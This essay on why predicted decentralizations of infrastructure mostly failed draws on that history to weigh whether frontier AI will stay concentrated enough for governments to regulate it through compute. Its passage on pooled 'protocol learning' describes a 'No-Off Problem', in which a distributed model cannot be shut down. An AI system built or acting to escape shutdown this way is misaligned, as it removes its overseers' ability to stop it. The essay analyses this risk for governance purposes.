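# Why predicted decentralizations of infrastructure mostly failed, and what this implies for governing AI

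## What was forecast, and what "decentralized" means

A system is decentralized when its hardware, ownership or control is spread over many independent parties. Since the late 1960s, engineers, activists and social scientists have forecast decentralization for one kind of infrastructure after another, usually because a new machine had become small and cheap enough for a household to own. Four of those forecasts bear on the current argument over whether the most capable AI systems will stay with a few companies, which governments could regulate, or spread to more users than any government could regulate.

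| System | Prediction | Roughly when | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home power | Households would generate their own electricity and hardly need a utility | 1970s onward | Panels on millions of roofs, mostly still tied to the grid |
| Desktop manufacturing | People would make goods at home or in local workshops, with 3D printers and similar machines | Mid-2000s to early 2010s | Mass production stayed in factories |
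| Peer-to-peer networks | Users' own computers would exchange files and messages without central servers | Around 2000 | A few platform companies dominate |
| Cryptocurrency | Money would move without banks or other intermediaries | 2008 onward | Open ledgers, with large mining pools and exchanges |

Solar panels, 3D printers, file-sharing programs and Bitcoin all found users, some of them in great numbers, and all four remain in use. But most of the centralized systems they were expected to replace did not disappear.

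The expectation is older than any of these machines except the solar panel. Schrape's *Digital Technology and the Promise of Decentralization* traces it from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a Californian guide to tools for people who wanted to make things for themselves, first published in 1968. The 1971 edition had a print run of more than a million, but few readers lived by it. Most lacked the technical skill, and the people around its founder, Stewart Brand, came to associate self-sufficiency with "mind-numbing labor and loneliness". People then placed the same hope in computers, later in the early web, and then in the user-written sites of the 2000s. In 2005 the technology writer Kevin Kelly predicted that by 2015 everyone alive would, on average, write a song, author a book, make a video, keep a blog and code a program. People next placed their hope in 3D printing, and then in the blockchain,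 the shared ledger underneath a cryptocurrency. Schrape finds that none of these expectations came true, and that a few technology companies came to dominate the internet economy.

Schrape argues that people keep forecasting decentralization because they simplify in the same ways each time. They consider a technology apart from the economy in which people will use it, assume that the whole population will share the habits of early enthusiasts, and forget the previous round of forecasts. The forecast is also useful whether or not it is right, because it recruits volunteers, attracts attention and helps companies justify what they already wanted to do. This explains fairly well why the promise persists. It is weaker evidence that the next such promise must fail, because Schrape is writing about visions of a transformed society, and almost any real outcome looks disappointing next to those.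 Schrape also grants that the internet still works by distributed control at a purely technical level.

### Hardware, ownership and control

"Decentralized" can describe where the hardware sits, who owns it, or who controls it. These are separate matters, so an internet can have scattered machinery and still be dominated by a handful of companies.

A leased solar panel shows the difference. It sits on a family's roof, but a developer, possibly in another state, owns it. The family pays a fixed rent or buys the electricity at an agreed price. According to *The Rise of Third-Party Solar* (2026), an account of the American market by the law firm Mayer Brown, the developer also manages the system's output and maintains any batteries under these contracts. The hardware is as dispersed as anyone in the 1970s could have wished, but the developer makes most of the decisions about it.

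Such leases are common. The share of the US residential market in which a third party owns the system rose from 40% to 52% during 2024, according to research-firm figures cited by Mayer Brown. Brady (2026), in *Tax credits for solar panels are available*, reports that third parties owned just over half of the systems installed in the first three quarters of 2025. (That share covers only new installations; the country has about 5.8 million solar homes in all.) High interest rates had already made solar loans unattractive. Then a 2025 law ended the federal tax credit for households that buy their panels but kept a credit for companies that own and lease them. Legislators thus gave the industry a reason to shift ownership of new rooftop solar from households to companies, even though the panels are still on people's homes.

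Control of equipment can also be separate from its location and ownership. In early 2015 the manufacturer Enphase and the utility Hawaiian Electric reprogrammed some 800,000 microinverters, the small devices that convert a solar panel's output into current the grid can use, on the island of Oahu in a single day. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In One Day, 800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu*, Enphase had a two-way data link to each of its devices and received data from them every five minutes, so the upgrade only required sending new settings. These kept the panels running through irregularities in the grid's voltage or frequency that would previously have shut them off. The repair was sensible and helped keep the island's power steady, but it also meant that two companies could change the behaviour of equipment on thousands of roofs without visiting any of them.

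Sunrun (2026), the largest American provider of home batteries, does something comparable as a business. It has enrolled more than 80,000 Californian households, which have more than 110,000 batteries and are paid to take part. In the early evening, when demand peaks, it can discharge up to 425 megawatts from these batteries as if they were one power plant. Sunrun also reports in its results for the second quarter of 2026 that it sells certain new systems to a third party while keeping the servicing relationship with the customer. In those cases, a family houses equipment that an investor owns and Sunrun looks after.

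The same holds for communication networks. In a mesh network, devices pass traffic directly to their neighbours, so there is no trunk line that an authority could cut. The largest community-run mesh, guifi, has about 35,000 nodes, most of them in Catalonia, and prices its service at cost. But a network with the same wiring could have a single owner. As Phenomenal World's *Decentralize What?* (2019) points out, an ordinary internet provider could build a mesh and own every node in it.

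Writers on technology have drawn these distinctions slightly differently. FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, a reprint of a 2017 essay by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes the number of machines in a system from the number of people or organizations that control them. Buterin also calls a system logically decentralized if it could be cut in half, users included, and both halves would keep working independently. A language passes this test, but a blockchain fails because all its users have to agree on one ledger. Buterin concedes that this need for agreement makes it harder to keep control dispersed. His scheme does not treat ownership separately, which matters little for a ledger but a great deal for a solar lease.

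*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023), written for the engineers who write the internet's protocols, calls a function centralized when one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from it. This emphasis on control is right for governance, because a rule has to reach somebody who can change what the system does. Location and ownership matter mainly as clues to who that is, and they are unreliable clues. *Decentralisation* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) reviews the use of the idea across several disciplines and concludes that technical decentralization regularly comes with hopes for a new distribution of power but does not always deliver one.

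### Layers

A system has layers that depend on one another, and its builders may decentralize one while another stays under one party's control. Rosenthal's *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (2024) describes this happening to LOCKSS, which Rosenthal and Vicky Reich started around the turn of the century. In LOCKSS, libraries each keep their own copies of the journals they subscribe to, and their computers vote on whether a copy is damaged. Any library was meant to be able to join without permission. Storage was decentralized as planned, but the software proved too complicated for a second team to write its own version, so nearly all the programming came from Stanford University. A new member also needed the address of at least one existing member to find the rest, and the address every library knew was Stanford's.

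Rosenthal concludes that a system is only as decentralized as its least decentralized layer, but this holds only for essential layers. Whoever dominates a layer has control over its users to the extent that they would find it hard to replace or do without. Buterin gives the example of an online community that meets on one company's forum, with a general understanding that everyone will leave if the owners misbehave. The owners have almost no power over the community, even though it meets in one place.

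With that qualification, the rule is a good guide, and it explains a common result of decentralization efforts. Designers disperse the layer they were worried about, and, as Nottingham observes, centralization often reappears elsewhere, such as in the system's governance or the software that everybody runs.

### Counting the parties

In *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), Srinivasan and Lee proposed measuring how concentrated a layer is with the Nakamoto coefficient, named after the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. It is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half of the layer. If the largest shares are 30%, 20% and 15%, the coefficient is three, because the top two parties hold exactly 50% and the third brings the total to 65%. Srinivasan and Lee define the coefficient of a whole system as the lowest coefficient among its essential layers.

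They had first considered the Gini coefficient, economists' standard measure of inequality, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one party has everything. But it ignores the number of parties. They imagine a currency with 1,000 exchanges that have a Gini coefficient of 0.8, and ten miners (the operators who add new entries to the ledger) that have a Gini coefficient of 0.7. The exchanges look more concentrated by this measure, yet an attacker might need to take over 57 exchanges but only three miners.

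For Bitcoin in July 2017, Srinivasan and Lee counted five for mining, five for exchanges, five for software developers, three for the countries hosting the network's computers, and 456 for owners, including only addresses worth more than about $500,000. They counted one for the software those computers run, because most of them used the same program. Bitcoin's overall score was therefore one, since the lowest layer sets the score. Someone who thinks a shared program is harmless because anyone may read and copy it could leave out that layer, which raises the score to three. Adding a layer for governments with power over miners lowers it to one again, since most mining at the time took place in China. Srinivasan and Lee acknowledge this and leave the choice of layers to the reader, so the score, though a precise number, depends on the reader's judgment.

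It also assumes that the parties are independent. But one operator can pose as many parties, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack, and separate firms can act together. In the essay that FEE republished, Buterin remarks that miners with about 90% of Bitcoin's computing power were coordinated enough to attend the same conference.

The count is still useful, and it applies beyond cryptocurrency. On Oahu, the devices that Enphase reprogrammed made up roughly 60% of the island's distributed solar capacity. The coefficient is in the thousands if we count roofs, but one if we count companies able to send instructions to the inverters.

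### The terms for AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, computers produce the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, using enormous quantities of text, images and worked tasks. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Both use compute, or processing power, which in practice means specialized chips in data centres. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including any their developers have not released.

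The distinctions drawn for solar panels also apply to AI. A company might train one model across several distant data centres, which spreads out the hardware without changing who owns or controls it. Or it might publish the weights, after which anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training. The company can't recall those copies, though it may still be one of very few able to train the next model. Training and inference are different layers, and a handful of parties could train models while millions run them.

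AI is governable if public rules can reach the relevant actors and officials can check compliance and enforce the rules in time. Concentration makes this easier. Nottingham, drawing on Nathan Schneider's work, notes that central structures let the public focus its limited attention for oversight, but warns that whoever holds a choke point without accountability is tempted to abuse it.

The Nakamoto coefficient's threshold of half was made for ledgers and may not suit AI. It fits Bitcoin because anyone who controls a majority of the mining power can rewrite the ledger's recent history. Srinivasan and Lee allow for other thresholds where half is the wrong one. For a model that could help somebody build a weapon, a regulator may need a threshold close to 100%, because if ten organizations hold the model and the rules bind only nine of them, the tenth can still run it.

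## The view that frontier AI will stay in few hands

Some people expect the number of organizations that can build a frontier AI model to stay at about ten, because each generation of models costs more than almost anyone else can pay. A regulator could keep track of that many. The argument for this view rests partly on the record of failed forecasts of decentralization and partly on what it takes to build the models.

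The argument from history runs as follows:

1. The forecasts of decentralization for home power, desktop manufacturing, peer-to-peer networks and cryptocurrency mostly failed.
2. They failed because of increasing returns. The larger a producer or network already was, the cheaper or more useful it became, so small units lost out to large ones.
3. Frontier AI has stronger increasing returns than any of those four systems.
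4. So frontier AI will stay concentrated.

The explanation of the failures comes from David Rosenthal, a founder of the library network LOCKSS, who was writing about peer-to-peer systems. Most of the evidence about AI comes from researchers who study compute. The case for this view depends mostly on the explanation, because four failures are a small sample and a critic could call them hand-picked. But if increasing returns caused the failures, anyone can check whether they are also at work in AI.

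### How size becomes an advantage

Rosenthal takes the idea of increasing returns from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose *Increasing Returns* begins with a market that lacks them. Norway has only so many good sites for hydroelectric dams, so once builders have used the best ones, more hydropower costs more, and oil keeps a share of the market. In a market with increasing returns, rising costs don't limit the leader in this way. One of several start-ups gets ahead, perhaps by luck, and its size lowers its costs and attracts customers, which makes it larger still.

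Rosenthal (2014), in *Economies of Scale in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, applied this to networks that pay their members for contributing storage or processing power. Such a network should pay each member in proportion to their contribution. But running a thousand machines costs less than a thousand times as much as running one, so members who contribute more have higher profit margins.

Suppose the network pays $1 for each unit of storage, and that a unit costs a household 90 cents to supply but a warehouse only 60 cents. Both make money at first. If competition pushes the payment down to 80 cents, the warehouse still earns 20 cents a unit, while the household loses 10 cents and leaves. As this repeats, a few large contributors, or just one, come to dominate the network, even though anyone may join it.

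If the designers made payments grow faster than contributions, members would gain by pooling their machines and posing as one. Payments that grew more slowly than contributions would discourage size in principle, but only if they also grew more slowly than the costs of the most efficient member, which the network can't observe. To be safe, it would have to pay so little for extra contributions that few people would have much reason to take part. The owner of a warehouse full of machines could also get around the rule by registering as a thousand households. Rosenthal adds that when a more efficient machine comes out, its maker ships the scarce first units to its best customers, so large members have lower costs for a while before small ones can buy it.

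The other source of increasing returns is the network effect, in which a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join. Rosenthal (2018), in *It Isn't About The Technology*, argues that a few companies dominate the web for economic reasons, so better protocols won't dislodge them. Diaspora, an open-source social network launched in 2011, had just under 60,000 active users six years later, when Facebook had 1.37 billion daily users. Even if Diaspora had been as good as Facebook, people would have had to leave the network their friends were on. Rosenthal expects that Facebook would have copied it, bought it, or both if Diaspora had started to win those people over. Nobody can test that last claim, because Diaspora never grew large enough for Facebook to react.

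### Increasing returns in AI

A developer has to train a model before it can serve any customers, and training costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the model, so the training cost per user falls as the number of users rises. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference, serving around one billion users. A competitor with a tenth of the customers would need far less compute for inference but just as much for research and training, unless it could build an equally good model with less.

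*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months over 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, and developers made up most of the difference by spending more.

They spent more because the results were fairly predictable. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers increase its size, data and training compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. But the returns to compute diminish. Scaling laws typically follow a power law, in which each equal percentage reduction in error requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, so improvement gets steadily more expensive. The view therefore also depends on customers paying enough for the best models to finance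 the next ones.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. This resembles Arthur's loop, in which a lead brings in money that funds a larger lead. But Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in revenue even though it had reportedly spent just over 40% as much on cloud computing in 2025, so the company that buys the most compute doesn't automatically extend its lead. The evidence fits a contest among a few rich companies better than a coming monopoly, which is still consistent with the view that frontier AI will stay in few hands.

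### Spending and ownership

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four companies expected, as of October, to spend a total of $720–740 billion in 2026 on buildings and equipment: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level. With a fifth company included, the total could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Not all of this spending goes to frontier AI. Meta and Google, for example, also use many AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

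Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated as the total has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5%. On these figures, the Nakamoto coefficient for ownership of AI compute is three or four. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they count chips on delivery, which can be months before they are switched on, and put a significant minority of the world's compute under "Other".

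The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones building frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while Google and Meta own huge numbers but give only some to their frontier teams. Epoch AI therefore separately estimated how much compute the five developers with the most were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

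| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The five together used about 6 million, which Epoch AI thinks was probably less than half of the AI compute then in operation. The rest was running recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and much else. This is evidence against the idea that a few laboratories hold nearly all the world's chips.

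The leaders' share may not stay that low. In a deliberately simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their supply can hardly grow faster than the world's output of chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI doubts that the present pace can continue for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

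### Four properties of compute

People who hold this view care about concentration largely because it might make it possible to apply public rules to frontier AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best place to apply such rules because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rate compute high on all four properties and the other inputs to a model (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on none.

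Large collections of AI chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts across its data centres, about 76 times as much. Someone could still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding the building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But that figure comes from cloud services whose operators cooperate. No one has systematically tested such software against a customer trying to disguise the work.

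Compute is excludable because whoever has a chip can refuse to let others use it. A chip that is busy with one person's work also can't do another's at the same time. Ideas are harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried in the 1970s to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute and could in principle lose access to most of it if a few cloud companies cut them off. Export controls also rely on compute being excludable, but some chips get through. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips into China in 2024. It would take millions to come close to what the American companies own, and Epoch AI thinks smuggling that many is unlikely. Its figures don't include computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

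Officials can count chips and compare them by how many operations each performs per second. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100s. Measuring how much computing went into a particular model is harder. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. But Ansari points out that EU regulators rely on figures the developers report, and that the US and UK have had no independent way to check such figures either. A tamper-resistant counter built into each chip might solve this. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

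The supply chain depends largely on a single company at two points. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, depends on them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for chips in the 10-nanometre class and below, and Samsung had the rest. In chip design, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90%, based on figures from 2021 to 2023.

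Chip design, at least, now looks less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips had the computing power of almost 4 million H100s by the end of 2025, about a fifth of all the AI compute sold by then, so Nvidia's share of that total can't be much above 80%. The older figure covered only graphics processors, which exclude Google's chips, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Google, the main new designer, already owned more AI compute than any other company. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused. Ansari concludes that the period in which chip-making is concentrated enough for governments to build controls into the hardware is getting shorter, and that it may be too short for the controls that need the most development.

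All four ratings are for compute. Sastry and colleagues rate a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability, and think a single copy may need only a few dozen chips to run. The case for governing AI through compute is therefore strongest for training a frontier model or serving one to millions of people, and much weaker once someone outside the developer has the weights.

### What would refute it

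Rosenthal ends *Decentralized Systems Aren't* by asking whether a network can offer participants a viable business model with *decreasing* returns to scale, stop one operator from posing as many without making participation expensive for everyone, and develop its software without leaving everyone running the same program. A widely used network that met these conditions, and stayed dispersed in its essential layers for years, would refute the general thesis. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system, comes closest because it doesn't pay its members, so they have no profit to increase by growing. Rosenthal accepts it as an exception, but notes that a few large sites still list most of the content.

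The clearest refutation of this view would be more than one frontier model from organizations with a small fraction of the leaders' compute. A single success might depend on copying a leader's work. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that cheap improvements that drastically change what a model can do could undermine governing through compute, as could training spread over many data centres or lower-quality chips. A sustained fall in the five largest owners' share of the world's chips would also count against the view.

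If China built a complete supply chain of its own, Western export controls would lose much of their force, and it would be harder to govern AI by relying on its concentration. The forecast would be less affected, because frontier AI could still be in very few hands. Millions of households running last year's models on their own machines would not contradict the forecast, because it covers only frontier models.

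## The view that advanced AI will spread to everyone

Other researchers and entrepreneurs instead expect models about as good as the best to reach so many people that no regulator could keep track of them. One argument is that returns to compute diminish, so the leaders eventually gain little from spending more and everyone else catches up. Another is that many small contributors, if paid, could pool more computing power than any company owns.

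### Diminishing returns

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a "meek" developer, who never spends more than $1,000 on training a model, with a leader whose budget grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms help both. Effective compute, C, is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Some of a model's error in predicting text can't be removed, because nobody can fully predict what people write. The rest, the reducible error, is proportional to C^(−a), where a is a small positive number.

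Suppose both developers start with the same C, and call their reducible error at that point 1. The fixed-budget developer's C grows at rate g, thanks to chips and algorithms alone. The leader's grows at g + b, where b is the growth rate of the leader's budget. After t years the gap between their errors is

gap = e^(−agt) − e^(−a(g+b)t)

The gap is zero at the start. It opens because the leader's error falls faster, and closes again because both errors are heading for zero and the leader has less left to gain. It peaks when the two errors are falling equally fast:

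g · e^(−agt) = (g + b) · e^(−a(g+b)t)

Rearranging gives e^(abt) = 1 + b/g, so the peak comes at

t = ln(1 + b/g) / (ab)

For example, if effective compute per dollar grows fourfold a year (g = ln 4), the leader's budget grows threefold a year (b = ln 3), and a = 0.1, the gap peaks after about 5.3 years.

| Years | Leader's budget, as a multiple of the fixed one | Error left, fixed budget | Error left, leader | Gap (points) |
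|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 66.0% | 47.5% | 18.5 |
| 5.3 | about 340 | 47.9% | 26.7% | 21.2 |
| 10 | about 59,000 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 16.7 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 6.3% | 0.7% | 5.6 |

The last row only illustrates the mathematics. If both developers had started at $1,000, the leader would by then be spending $3.5 trillion on a model.

The formula estimates when the leaders' advantage over a developer with a fixed budget peaks, counting from when that budget last paid for a state-of-the-art model. With the parameters that Gundlach and colleagues prefer, including an exponent of 0.155, the peak comes after a little over three years. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, they get about ten. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000–50,000 to train in 2019, so on their account the leaders' advantage over anyone still spending that much should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

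The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model a given sum can run grows ninefold a year, which they call a conservative reading of falling prices. At that rate, a fixed budget soon covers the best model, and the gap disappears. They found some support on a public leaderboard, where the best models costing $0.50–1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) had been closing in on the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even wider.

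The price comparison has two weaknesses. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers six frontier models released between May 2025 and March 2026, warns that tests with a small fixed compute budget can miss what newer models achieve with more. The second weakness is that someone who buys cheap answers from a company's servers can use a model but doesn't control it. AI could spread to everyone this way while a handful of companies, and a regulator who can reach them, decide what it does.

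### The choice of measure

In the illustrative table, the gap between the leader and the fixed-budget developer falls from a peak of 21 points to under 6 by year 20. Over the same period, the fixed-budget developer goes from 1.8 times as many avoidable errors as the leader to nine times as many. Both descriptions are correct, but the fixed-budget developer appears to be catching up by the first measure and falling further behind by the second.

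In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), including the three people who wrote the original paper, made this ambiguity precise. They call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any measure with a ceiling is meek, because both developers eventually approach it. Under some mild conditions on its shape, a measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C.

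The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth of C. Taking the logarithm once turns the two developers' compute into two straight lines, one steeper than the other, whose ratio settles at a constant. Taking it again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference, so log log C is the border between measures on which the gap closes and measures on which it lasts. This function grows extremely slowly, since squaring C adds less than 0.7 to it. Most measures in use that have no ceiling grow faster.

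Many familiar measures come in pairs, with one of each kind:

| Capability | Gap closes | Gap persists |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Share of answers that are right | Number of nines of reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) |
| Writing software | Chance of finishing a task of a given length | Length of task the model finishes half the time |
| Games without draws | Chance of beating a given opponent | Playing strength on an open-ended scale |

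The two software measures can be closely related. If a task has many steps and the model has the same small chance of failing at each, the length of task it can finish half the time is roughly inversely proportional to that chance. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the score on a one-step test only from 99% to 99.9%, but it lets the model finish tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

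Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a stylized projection in which both developers start level with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the one with a fixed budget then moves along the same trend at about 55% of the leader's speed. The gap in their success rates on four-hour tasks rises and then falls, while the gap in the length of tasks they can complete keeps growing. After ten years the fixed-budget developer would be four and a half years behind the leader. If feasible task length doubles every seven months, as they assume, the tasks it could complete would be about 200 times shorter than the leader's.

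Regulators need to judge whether a danger depends on a model's absolute capability or on its capability relative to other models. If a model does most of its harm once it can guide a novice through making a weapon, the danger depends on a fixed threshold that many developers will eventually cross, and restricting a rival's chips would only delay this. If the danger lies in a contest, such as attackers against defenders in computer security, being slightly behind may mean losing every time. Chess illustrates both cases, since a cheap phone can beat the world champion but would still lose a match to a stronger engine. For this reason, Fogelson and colleagues expect some capabilities to be concentrated and others to be everywhere. Their theorems also concern the very long run, and a gap that closes in the limit can stay wide for decades.

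### Whether small developers share the progress

The weakest premise in the diminishing-returns argument is that g is the same for everyone. *Meek Models* takes its figure for algorithmic progress, 2.8-fold a year, from an estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that estimate by removing innovations one at a time from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to come from innovations that help more as compute increases, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gain rose to 3,360-fold. This is a long extrapolation, since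 their largest test models had under 30 million parameters, but it suggests that large developers have gained far more from better algorithms than small ones.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) statistically analyzes 809 models released between 2022 and early 2025. It attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold for the top models, while progress available to the whole field was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Some companies were also up to 61 times as efficient as small developers, which suggests they know things they don't share. But below the frontier, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. The study leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering, and relies on outside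 estimates for large proprietary models.

Fogelson and colleagues reply that none of this alters the long-run result, as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. That is true, but the size and timing of the gap change a great deal. Suppose that in the illustrative example the fixed-budget developer's effective compute only doubles each year, while the leader's still grows twelvefold. The gap then peaks at 7.1 years instead of 5.3, and its maximum doubles to 44 points. After 20 years it is still 24 points, more than the maximum in the original example. How strongly progress depends on scale in current models is an open question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) left it to future work for lack of frontier models trained at sufficiently different scales.

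Gundlach and colleagues model systems that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, where there is only so much to learn. They are unsure whether convergence holds for systems trained by trial and error or on data that other models produce, methods that developers now also use.

### Pooling computers

If greater scale does keep improving AI models, small contributors might still reach that scale together. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that many independent participants train a model jointly and receive shares in it according to the computing power they contribute.

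Long doesn't expect volunteers to be enough. The largest volunteer network, Folding@home, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (a measure of computing speed) in March 2020, when people lent their machines to coronavirus research. The 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 could deliver around 350 exaFLOPS. But paid networks have grown far larger than volunteer ones. Bitcoin's miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's chips would draw at full power.

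The comparison is in watts because Bitcoin mining involves none of the arithmetic that training does. It shows that payment can attract an enormous amount of hardware, but not that a comparable stock of AI chips is available, and five companies already own most of those chips. The ratio has also shrunk. Bitcoin's 2022 figure is only nine times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI alone was using by the end of 2025.

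Long's scheme has to keep its contributors interested after training ends. If anyone could copy the finished weights, a company could run the model more cheaply in one data centre, and the shares would be worthless. So the network must split the weights among its members so that no group can reassemble them for less than the cost of training the model again. Each use of the model would require a credential, which members earn by contributing and can sell. The network must also check that members did the work they claim, since they could save money by faking it. Long reports no effective way to prove this for frontier training. One substitute is to make members put down a deposit, recheck some of their work at random, and destroy the deposit of anyone caught cheating. Training across slow and unreliable connections is a further engineering problem.

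Even if all of it worked, the economics would favour large members. Long counts it as an advantage that whoever computes most cheaply earns the highest return, but Rosenthal expects paid networks to concentrate for this reason. Long also notes that owners of big data centres could join. The network might then pool more compute than any company has while a few companies own most of the model.

Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk of the idea. A company can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but stopping one spread over a network would require nearly all the members to leave at about the same time. The more the model earns, the less they will want to leave, and the easier it is to recruit replacements. Outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run by joining and submitting bad work, though they would lose their deposits. This is possible only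 while the checks on submitted work are imperfect, so solving the verification problem would leave physically cutting communications as the only way to stop a run in an emergency.

Long still believes the approach would lower risk overall, because the training data and methods would be public and no single member could remove the model's safeguards. Both benefits depend on the members governing themselves well, but they are paid to keep the model in use.

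### Combining models

Contributors could also combine finished models instead of training a new one. In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Trask argues that different models make different mistakes, so a well-weighted combination beats any single model in it, and that whenever a company releases a stronger model, the network can add it and stay ahead. Trask reports that the US government had just banned Anthropic's Fable model, and that within 24 hours users could get better results by combining other models.

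The evidence Trask cites comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives customers access to many developers' models. Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* describes a test on 100 research tasks in which several models answered and another model merged their answers. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 together scored 69.0%, while Fable 5 alone scored 65.3%. Three cheaper models together scored 64.7% at half the cost of Fable 5, although Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which is neither small nor open, wrote the final answers.

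Much of the gain came from repeating and merging answers rather than from combining different models. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8% alone and 65.5% when it answered twice and merged its own answers. Replacing one of those runs with GPT-5.5 raised the score to 67.6%. A leading company could therefore get about three quarters of this improvement using only its own best model. The published results include no panel made up only of Fable 5, which would be the natural comparison. *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reports that adding a third frontier model produced no overall gain in an earlier round.

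Studies disagree about whether combining different models works better than sampling one model repeatedly. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that combining different models consistently did better. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, got the opposite result with the same six models. Repeated answers from the best model scored 65.7, while the mixture scored 59.1. They found that weak models lower the average quality by more than their variety adds. Diversity seems to help when the models are about equally good, which makes it a poor way for small models to overtake much better ones.

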